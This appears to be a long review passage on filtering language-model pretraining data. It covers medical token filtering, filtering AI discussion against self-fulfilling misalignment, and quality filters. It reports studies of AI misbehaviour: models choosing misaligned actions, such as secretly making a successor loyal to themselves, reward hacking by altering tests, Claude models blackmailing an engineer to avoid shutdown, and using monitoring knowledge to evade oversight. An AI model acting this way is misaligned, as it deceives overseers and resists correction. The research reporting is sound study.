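All of these filters delete whole documents. Rathi and Radford also tried filtering individual tokens. Suppose a long article on hydroponic farming mentions once that sterile growing conditions help prevent food poisoning. A document filter aimed at medicine must either keep the mention or delete the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the few words about food poisoning.

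Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the field to remove and biology as the neighbouring field to keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages, and filtered the medical tokens in two ways:

- Loss masking: the model reads medical tokens as context, but the training program doesn't adjust its weights to predict them.
- Token removal: a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model neither reads it nor learns to predict it.

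Masking leaves sentences whole, but the model still gets the medical words as input and may learn something about them. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

The two methods can be compared by their effective compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. After token removal, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

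Filtering out medical text also weakened the models in biology, though much less than in medicine. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. In multiple-choice tests of the largest models, token filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to near chance and slightly lowered scores in biology. It had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. In a separate series of runs, stricter thresholds also made the models worse at non-medical text.

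The advantage of token filtering seems more likely to come from removing less of the harmless text than from a better classifier. On its own labelled test set, the document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier, though the two tasks aren't the same.

Developers want most models to know medicine, so this experiment also shows what users would face if a filter accidentally removed a useful field. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the largest models' answers to common health questions, and token filtering made them about ten times less correct. Some answers were obviously broken, repeating the same words over and over, while others were fluent but false. One response suggested that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

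### Refusing questions about a missing field

Critics argue that a model must know about a harm to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford tested this by treating health as the forbidden topic. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer ordinary requests as usual, then gave them new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering did badly because it produced a model that refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. These results contradict the critics on token removal but support them on document filtering, which is the method developers use.

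Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only needs to detect that a question contains words it never trained on, without having to understand them. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because the words in an insult usually appear in harmless training text too. That may be why Li and colleagues found the opposite for toxic text, where exposure during pretraining made models easier to correct.

To check this explanation, they trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infections while still answering questions about strokes. That may be enough if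 the filter is meant to remove a whole field, but not if it is meant to separate safe from dangerous questions within a field.

### Effects on other fields

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one field can have substantial unintended effects on another. Several recent experiments partly answer this question.

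Filtering has side effects partly because a filter must be very thorough to work. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. If the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the models became much better at Spanish. A developer who wants to eliminate a field therefore has a reason to remove neighbouring subjects too, in case they contain some of it. Shilov and colleagues also tested two filters on Wikipedia, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For the same loss of biology knowledge, both filters preserved knowledge of neighbouring subjects less well than a gradient-based method that confines biology to a removable part of the model.

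*DETER* (2026) describes a harsher approach that filters out medical text and also trains the model against it during pretraining. The suppression also affected biology. Limiting the suppression to the medical words in each document reduced this side effect but weakened the protection. When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless page, this approach does more harm than filtering alone, because the model misses the page and is also trained against its content.

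Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than text, also filter out whole categories of data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering is the usual safeguard for such models. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers excluded many viral proteins. Vaccine researchers study the same viruses, so here too the deleted data has legitimate users.

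The rest of a corpus can make up for some of what a filter removes. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much. Many of their experiments used chess, where the rules define correct behaviour exactly. A player whose king is in check, for example, may make only moves that end the attack. Marosi and Antal trained models on game records but turned off learning for some or all of the moves made in check. These models took longer to learn the rule, even compared with other models that predicted the rest of the game equally well. Turning off learning for the same proportion of random moves did not cause this delay.

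Even so, the models learned a lot about replying to check without direct training. Among the legal replies to a check, models trained only on games without checks gave the top rank to the move actually played in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. Models without direct training mostly lacked the rule that a player must get out of check. One model was given full games as input but was never trained to predict a reply to check, and it still gave about half of its probability to moves that left the king in check.

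Marosi and Antal summarise the effect of partial removal in a formula. If a filter keeps a fraction f of the examples of a skill, then for models that have made equal progress on everything else:

odds of a correct answer = f × (odds after training on all the examples) + (1 − f) × (odds after training on none)

This gives another estimate for the invented filter that wrongly deleted 15% of the harmless pages about a small group. Suppose a model trained on all of those pages assigns a probability of 50% to the correct answer to a question, which is odds of 1, and a model trained on none of them has odds of 0.014, the same ratio as in the most advanced chess models. The filtered model's odds are then 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.014, or about 0.85, which is a probability of 46%. If the filter deleted 90% of the pages, the probability would be 10%.

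Those losses of 4 and 40 points are far larger than the 0.5 and 8 points implied by Smith and colleagues' comparison between topics. They come from removing examples of the same skill, a kind of evidence that the comparison between topics couldn't provide. But results for chess moves may not carry over to questions about groups of people. The formula worked without adjustment for the chess rule and for the capitals of countries in a language model with 7 billion parameters. For several other skills, it was much less accurate until the researchers fitted it to the data.

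The rest of the corpus also helped less as models improved, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filters work better on larger models, but the effect applies equally to harmless topics that a filter removes by mistake. Marosi and Antal used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict fairly accurately how removing examples would delay a 7-billion-parameter model in learning six skills. A developer could run the same kind of inexpensive test on sexual health or minority history before paying for a full training run.

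### Knowledge and propensity

Deleting biology text can make a model safer, but deleting toxic text sometimes seemed to make safety training less effective. *Deep Ignorance* argues that the results differ because knowledge requires precise facts and propensities such as rudeness do not. A model learns a scientific fact from a small part of the training data, so a developer can stop the model from learning it by deleting that part. A model trained without examples of a bad behaviour may still be able to produce it, and may understand less well what to avoid.

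Some of the evidence for this comes from other teams. *Deep Ignorance* cites work by Lee and colleagues, who durably removed abilities from models with up to 500 million parameters by training them on filtered data. It also reports testing models from the Safety Pretraining project, whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text. Those models did not consistently retain their safety training better than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review of the field, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

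Other results fit less well. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which filtering failed to give lasting protection for niche scientific topics, even though knowledge of these topics is clearly precise. They also cite a finding that one filter was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, and suggest that the details of a filter may matter a lot.

Removing data also changes some of a model's tendencies, at least before post-training. Base models trained on data filtered for toxicity were less likely to produce toxic text. The hypothesis is therefore plausible only as a claim about how well the effect lasts, or about how the model responds to later safety training.

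The experiments behind the hypothesis may also differ in how much of the target material their filters catch. In tests, the biology blocklist caught 98% of its target documents. Toxicity filters may miss a much larger share of theirs, because people disagree about what is toxic. A fairer comparison would train two models on the same corpus, one with a field removed and the other with a behaviour removed. The filters would catch an equal share of each, and both models would get the same post-training.

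Rathi and Radford's explanation for their refusal results suggests that the effect of filtering may depend on how easily a filter can separate the target from the text around it, regardless of whether the target is knowledge or a propensity. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a filter can find most medical text and a model can recognise medical questions. Insults share most of their words with harmless text, and a niche topic shares most of its words with the rest of its field, so both are harder to separate.

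Computer security would be a good test of whether precision or separability matters more, because attackers and defenders need precise knowledge of the same flaws. Casper and colleagues list it among the unresolved cases. If precision matters more, a filter should be able to remove hacking skills durably. If separability matters more, the filter will either leave many of those skills in place or remove defenders' skills too.

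## An experiment that removes discussion of AI

Some researchers propose deleting text about AI from training data. Training corpora contain novels about murderous computers, news reports about misbehaving chatbots and research papers on models that deceive their developers. They worry that a model trained on this text will behave the same way. This filter is meant to change how the model tends to behave, whereas the biology filters were meant to keep the model from learning about biology.

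### Why text about AI might matter

Suppose a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI assistant and that its developers plan to shut it down. The most likely continuation depends partly on what AI systems did in similar passages of the training data. A model could therefore act against its developers' intentions because its training data described AI systems doing so. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discusses this risk, called self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025).

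Some evidence suggests that models apply descriptions of AI to themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. The article also reports that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its training data included transcripts from Anthropic's own research on deception. Turner told Transformer that the mechanism is likely real but the problem is still "pretty hypothetical".

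Others doubt that deleting such text would matter for long. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, argues that any AI smart enough to be dangerous could work out that resources are useful and that it can't finish a task if it is shut down. Both this argument and Turner's worry could be right if weaker models imitate what they have read and stronger ones reason their way to the same behaviour.

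A second reason to delete text about AI is to keep models from learning things that would help them evade security measures. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes removing documents on how models work internally and on how developers detect and stop misbehaving ones. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model without this material would have to invent its own ways around security measures and would be more likely to make mistakes that people notice.

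### Four models and a crude blocklist

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about the same amounts of text in pretraining and midtraining as those in *Deep Ignorance*. The four main models differ only in their text about AI:

- Unfiltered: ordinary web text.
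- Filtered: the same text without most discussion of AI.
- Misaligned stories added: unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI makes the wrong choice in a high-stakes situation.
- Aligned stories added: unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI makes the right choice.

The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens. Many imitate research papers, news articles or textbook chapters rather than fiction, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

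The filter is a blocklist with two rules. One deletes any document that contains a term from lists of general AI vocabulary, AI companies, AI safety organisations and fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other deletes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". Together they flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents.

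Tice and colleagues wanted their blocklist to catch all 230 labelled examples of AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people, so they accepted many false alarms. The filter deleted, for example, a podcast transcript that was partly an advert for a networking course. The list includes "transformer", the type of neural network behind language models, so the filter probably deleted pages about electrical transformers too. The researchers consider the blocklist unsuitable for commercial models.

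The rule about negative words, which caused most of the deletions, makes this partly a viewpoint filter. It would keep a page that praises a hospital's robot and delete one that calls the same robot dangerous, so the remaining text about robots is more favourable than the text on the web.

To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor share the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values while appearing to evaluators to follow the developers' specification. The researchers presented each scenario in eight formats, with the two options in both orders, so a model that guessed or always picked the first option would score 50%.

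Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 on a textbook. The added stories cover only the scenarios in the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after identical post-training. It also includes two other models from the same study.

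| Training data | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned stories throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned stories in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Unfiltered, aligned stories throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
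| Filtered, aligned stories throughout | 4% | 4% | 16% | 13% |

### How much deletion helped

Filtering alone made the base model noticeably less likely to choose misaligned actions, especially on the textbook questions. Adding aligned stories worked much better, but unlike filtering, it involved training on material similar to the test. The researchers generated about 2,800 aligned stories for each article question, and when they posted a draft of *Alignment Pretraining* online in December 2025, one commenter suspected that this similarity produced much of the effect. The textbook questions only partly address this concern, since the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar themes.

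A further experiment supports the commenter's suspicion. Tice and colleagues tried fiction that wasn't based on the test scenarios, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it reduced misaligned choices much less. They suggest the effect was weaker because long stories are mostly plot and scenery, but they accept that similarity to the test may explain the difference. Neither the unfiltered nor the filtered model trained on synthetic stories, so this criticism doesn't apply to the comparison between them.

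The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce, and this model was the most likely to choose an option because of its position. Some of the gap between the models may therefore reflect how well each one understood the questions. The filter also removed favourable and neutral text about AI, not just alarming text, so the result doesn't establish that stories of AI villains caused the misaligned choices.

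One result after post-training fits Turner's theory. Telling the unfiltered model "You are an AI assistant" raised its misaligned choices on article questions from 35% to 41%, while the filtered model stayed at 31%. On textbook questions, the same sentence raised the unfiltered model's rate by ten points and the filtered model's by one. This would make sense if the unfiltered model had learned to expect AI assistants in particular to behave badly. However, the sentence lowered the rate for Meta's Llama 2 from 44% to 30%, so its effect also depends on other parts of training.

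Filtering added little once the training data included the aligned stories. On article questions, it lowered misaligned choices from 9% to 4% before post-training, but after post-training the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one (16% compared with 13%). When both models were prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the filtered model did slightly better (7% compared with 9%). Tice and colleagues conclude that such a small benefit doesn't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

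### More misaligned stories, fewer misaligned choices

The model trained on misaligned stories throughout was slightly worse than the unfiltered model before post-training, but better afterwards. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action in 27% of article questions, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later, as in the experiment that added 4chan posts. If so, deleting accounts of AI misbehaviour could make post-training less effective.

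The timing of the stories complicates this explanation. A model trained on them only in midtraining chose misaligned actions 45% of the time after post-training. The model trained on them throughout saw about eleven times as many, including the same amount in midtraining, but ended up far less misaligned. Its rate of misaligned actions fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned stories hadn't changed. The researchers can't explain this, and they can't rule out chance because they trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000.

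If the pattern is real, the text at the end of pretraining matters most. A developer worried about self-fulfilling misalignment could then check the relatively small midtraining collection carefully and leave the main web crawl alone. Even the effect of late stories weakened after post-training, from 67% to 45%.

The December draft reported that misaligned stories added only in midtraining left the post-trained model worse than the unfiltered one (60% compared with 46%). This is consistent with the later result, because late exposure was harmful in both versions. The researchers withdrew another of the draft's findings, that harmless further fine-tuning returns a model to the tendencies it had before post-training. A larger test did not reproduce it, and they added a note to *Alignment Pretraining* saying that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

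### Costs and limits of the test

As in *Deep Ignorance*, a crude blocklist deleted about a tenth of the documents with little effect on general ability. Across seven standard tests, the filtered model averaged 48% and the unfiltered one 49%, and both scored 53% on MMLU. The models trained with aligned stories averaged 45–47%. Their largest losses were on tests of common sense and easy science questions, which have no obvious connection to the stories.

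None of the seven tests focuses on knowledge of AI, which the filter should have reduced the most. MMLU includes a set of machine-learning questions, but the paper gives only the overall score. The filtered model could be much worse at explaining how a neural network learns, or why a chatbot might mislead its user, without these averages showing it.

The misalignment questions are also much simpler than real situations. A model only has to choose between two described actions, so a good score may mean only that it recognises the approved answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time under a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The 6.9-billion-parameter models aren't capable enough for more realistic tests, in which a model carries out a long task using software tools.

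Post-training may also reduce misaligned actions about as much as adding aligned stories does. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size, chose misaligned actions 15% of the time without any of the added stories. Tice and colleagues achieved 13% with aligned stories and 31% with filtering. OLMo 3's pretraining data also differs, so post-training may not be the only reason for its low rate.

The researchers also fine-tuned their four main models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. This kind of training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models showed this effect, and neither filtering nor aligned stories consistently protected against it.

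### The argument from missing context

The most detailed objection to filtering came from a commenter called Jozdien in the discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*. Jozdien expected filtering to make models more aligned at first but to cause other kinds of misalignment later, because developers' training signals are imperfect.

The main example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by cheating. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for succeeding at a task, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, and the model can sometimes get the reward by altering the tests instead. If the pretraining data never mentions reward hacking, the model may try it less often, but it will probably still discover it eventually and be rewarded for it. Jozdien argues that such a model is then more likely to draw the wrong lesson from the reward and less likely to correct itself,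 because the deleted text contained most of the information about which AI actions people consider good or bad.

Tice and colleagues' post-training included no reinforcement learning, so their experiment didn't test this. Their closest test was fine-tuning on harmful advice. If missing context made models generally more vulnerable to bad training signals, the filtered model should have done worse than the others, but it didn't consistently do worse. This is weak evidence against Jozdien's argument, because training a model on bad medical advice is different from rewarding it for cheating.

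The paper's team, which includes O'Brien, replied that it did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. Its main concern was that a filtered model would reason much worse about AI, making it less useful for AI safety research and for advising policymakers and the public on the risks. The team preferred to keep the text and add good examples, perhaps about a separate character marked by a special token. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* had similarly argued that if developers want a moderately superhuman AI to help them align much stronger ones, it has to know how alignment fails.

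This debate doesn't rule out a narrower filter. The paper accepts that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when it is being watched. Removing only those accounts would delete far less than 9.3% of a corpus, and the biology experiments suggest that filters can remove this kind of technical knowledge if they catch nearly all of it. But the same accounts are useful to a model that helps people design better monitors, so a developer would need to decide what each model is for. Turner opposes any attempt to limit the public discussion itself and asks developers to change how they train models instead.

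### Later experiments

Studies published since then mostly add text about AI rather than delete it. They provide indirect evidence about filtering, because deletion matters only if descriptions of AI in the training data still affect a model's behaviour after post-training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on aligned documents, one on misaligned documents and one on neither. All three then received reasoning training, including reinforcement learning, but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy trained on aligned documents still scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents worst, though the gaps were smaller. The differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned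 documents usually scored about the same, and when the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

In every one of OpenAI's chat tests, the copy trained on accounts of misbehaviour did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set of documents, and in some it did substantially better. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment failures may make them more salient to a model and so help it learn good behaviour. This result is evidence against deleting such text, although the experiment covers one model and about 340 million tokens of documents per copy.

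Anthropic's results support the worry about science fiction more strongly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers conclude that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on expectations about AI that it learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction.

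They then trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effect in OpenAI's experiment. The two companies used different models and documents, and Anthropic's documents explain general principles as well as describing choices. Kutasov and colleagues did not delete any science fiction, so their explanation of where the bad expectations came from is still a conjecture.

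*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training overrides the effect of such documents, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter.

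The model that now favoured profit still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. It had retained the information in the documents, but they no longer influenced its choices. If this also holds for ordinary web text, a few contrary examples in post-training could cancel the influence of a great many stories about AI villains, so deleting the stories would achieve little. In a filtered model, a few bad examples in post-training could likewise undo any benefit of the deletion.

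## Experiments that weaken or drop quality filters

Gao found that a strict quality filter produced worse language models than a moderate one. This was an early challenge to the assumption that quality filters are harmless, which developers mostly make because spam and broken pages have little value.

OpenAI never released GPT-3's quality filter, so Gao trained a similar classifier to distinguish pages in OpenWebText2 from ordinary pages in Common Crawl. Gao ran the filter at six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of text from each. Average accuracy on 13 tests rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell. Several tests were too noisy to show a trend, but on almost all 13, some other model beat the one trained on the most heavily filtered text. The training sets were the same size, so a shortage of text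 can't explain the fall.

Gao then looked at what the strict settings discarded. The share of remaining pages that resembled books stayed about the same until the filter discarded around 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share that resembled medical abstracts began dropping earlier. Scores on LAMBADA, a test built from passages of novels, fell only after book-like text had become scarce, and scores on questions about medical research followed a similar pattern. A filter that selected good writing in general should have raised the share of book-like text as it became stricter, because junk pages don't resemble books.

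### Training on the whole crawl

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto of Stanford University tested whether developers need quality filters at all. A filter that helps a small, briefly trained model may hold back a larger one, so they compared datasets by the best loss that any amount of computing power could reach:

L*(D) = the minimum, over all M and N, of the loss after training on D

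Here D is the dataset, M is the number of parameters and N is the number of training steps. In practice, the researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer, until the loss stopped improving much or they ran out of computing power.

The researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, because running the experiment on the full crawl would be far too expensive. They applied five filters to the smallest sample.

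| Filter | Share of text kept | Tokens left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English language | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (the three above and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

The unfiltered text did worse than all five filtered versions when computing power was low, but better than all of them when it was high. For models with 15 million parameters, it seemed unlikely ever to catch up with the four looser filters. For models with 330 million or more, it beat all five filters if training went on long enough, and it took the lead sooner in larger models. A model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered text reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

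The researchers measured loss on two filtered datasets, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and on Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts. The larger models predicted clean text better when trained on unfiltered text than when trained on filtered text. Scores on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same trends.

The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, about a hundred novels, so a model trained on them sees the same text many times. To check whether this shortage explained the result, the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than was left of RefinedWeb, and the unfiltered text still gave better results. Strict filtering can also leave too little text for very large models. The full DCLM-Baseline corpus has about 3.8 trillion tokens, which the researchers consider too few for a model with a trillion parameters,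 even if training repeats the text.

### Junk text and wrong answers

Mohri and colleagues added junk to the unfiltered sample to see how much bad text a model can tolerate. One kind was strings of words made of random letters. The other was extra pages from the crawl with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the sample.

Both kinds of junk made the smallest model worse, but they harmed larger models less. Adding pages with their words shuffled improved the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training, except in the mixture with the most junk. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a page about Portugal, for example, still links the country with Lisbon.

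The shuffled pages did some harm at the start of a document, where there isn't yet enough context to identify a page as shuffled. When the researchers measured loss on only the first token, the advantage of adding shuffled pages disappeared. This fits their explanation that a large model can learn from junk without damage as long as the context shows that it is junk.

In their linear toy model, which can always tell junk from good text, the harm depends on how many patterns the model has room for. If the data contains ρ patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, strongest first, and there is room for r of them, the lowest possible loss exceeds the unavoidable noise by the following sum, which is zero once r reaches ρ:

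σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ

A second model covers bad text that looks just like good text. It treats a language model's answer as a vote among similar passages in the training data. Let p be the right answer's share of the vote before filtering, g the fraction of right passages that the filter keeps, and b the fraction of wrong passages that it keeps. Then:

right answer's share after filtering = p × g ÷ (p × g + (1 − p) × b)

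A filter raises the share of correct passages if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong passages than of the right ones, however much of the corpus it deletes. In an invented example, 90% of the passages on how to treat chlamydia are right. A quality filter that keeps 80% of the right passages and 40% of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 95%. A blocklist might do the reverse, because clinics name body parts and sellers of fake cures avoid naming them. If it keeps 40% of the right passages and 80% of the wrong ones, the correct share falls to 82%. A filter can thus mislead a model about a topic without removing the topic from the corpus.

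The formula also implies that a filter can add little accuracy if most passages are already right. To check whether they are, the researchers had GPT-5 mini judge crawled pages that matched keywords from exam questions in astronomy, biology, medical genetics and world religions. In every subject, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least twelve to one. These exam questions have settled answers, though, and pages about vaccines or elections could be split much more evenly.

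### The projection to 10³⁰ operations

As the collection grows, models need more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token unfiltered sample to overtake the best model trained on RefinedWeb's selection. It needed about three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens and about ten over one of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes, while a model with 80 million parameters never caught up on the largest sample.

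From this pattern, Mohri and colleagues estimated that training on the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The estimate was similar whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the crawl. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on the whole crawl about 40 times, and the second implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

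The crossing point is about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the paper's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest training runs. The paper also cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030, which would still be ten times too small. The researchers accept that filtering will remain important for developers who lack the computing power to reach that point, which currently includes all developers.

The projection is also very uncertain, because the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the researchers' largest sample. The projection covers only RefinedWeb, not the stricter DCLM-Baseline. A small random sample contains few duplicate pages, while the full crawl contains many, although the researchers doubt this matters much. Their crawl dates from before 2023, so it has little machine-written text. Because they did no post-training and mainly measured loss, the experiments provide good evidence about how much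 a model can learn from messy text, but none about how a finished assistant would behave.

### What a quality classifier gains

When the amount of training is fixed and text is plentiful, quality filters still help. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Filtering improved average scores by a relative 1–5%. One of their sources, FineWeb, had 4.13 trillion tokens, so even a strict filter left enough of its text for training.

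However, the gains can be narrow. The researchers also tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which selects educational pages. It raised scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, by 11%, but changed scores on the other seven tests by about 1% or less.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* examines why quality classifiers work. The researchers filtered a web corpus using several trusted collections as references, then trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Stricter filtering mostly improved scores on the easier part of ARC, and the best reference was a set of ARC's own questions. But strict filters often made models worse at predicting the reference collection itself, so the improvement can't have come from selecting text that resembled it.

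The researchers trace this to how the classifier scores a page. The score rises with the ratio

(how likely the page is in the trusted collection) ÷ (how likely it is on the ordinary web)

A page can therefore score highly because it is unlike most web pages, even if it doesn't closely resemble the trusted collection. On this account, much of the benefit comes from avoiding bad web text. The classifier can also favor irrelevant features. The researchers trained one classifier on short example answers, and it gave higher scores to short documents.

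In another experiment, the researchers used a filter to build a large trusted collection from the top 20% of the web text. A model trained directly on that collection scored 50.1%. They then used the collection as the reference for a second filter and kept only the top 1%, and a model trained on that text scored 53.8%. This partly conflicts with their advice not to look for a tiny "golden" subset, since the better selection was itself very strict. However, the web corpus had 32 trillion tokens, so they could discard almost all of it without repeating text.

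Another result supports their advice better. Models trained on pages with average scores predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than a model trained on that 5% did. The researchers suggest that the average pages may be more varied.

### Selecting for variety

Quality filters score each page alone, while methods that select for diversity compare pages with each other. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on FineWeb. Models trained on quality-filtered text did well early, but their advantage shrank as training continued. In a separate test on text with more duplication, a model trained on the top 20% of pages ended up performing worse than one trained on all of them.

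A method that selected only for diversity, by removing pages with similar meanings, did worse than using FineWeb unchanged. The researchers attribute this to the loss of too many good pages. Selecting for both quality and diversity improved average scores by 2.6% over FineWeb and by 0.7% over the next-best method.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, also found that a combination worked best. They measured diversity with a version of the Vendi score that compares gradients, so two pages count as different if they would push a model's weights in different directions. They trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using half of the available text, and averaged the results of ten tests. The last column leaves out one of these, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

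| Selection method | DCLM | FineWeb | FineWeb without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Quality | 53.0% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| Diversity | 52.9% | 45.6% | 44.3% |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0% | 46.5% | 44.6% |

On FineWeb, quality filtering scores lower overall than random page selection only because of BoolQ, where the score fell from 64.1% to 49.5%, about chance level. Without BoolQ, quality filtering beats random selection by about a point, and adding diversity gains only another half point. Combining quality and diversity ranks first in every column of results, but the margins are small enough that one unusual test can change the order of the other methods.

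A filter can also remove material that standard tests of English don't measure. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly adds the pages that differ most from those it has already selected. The paper compares this method with the classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, with each keeping 40% of a web crawl. The model trained on the quality-filtered text did better on seven language tests (50.2% compared with 48.9%) but was worse at predicting code. The gap in code remained even when code from a separate collection made up 30% of the training data.

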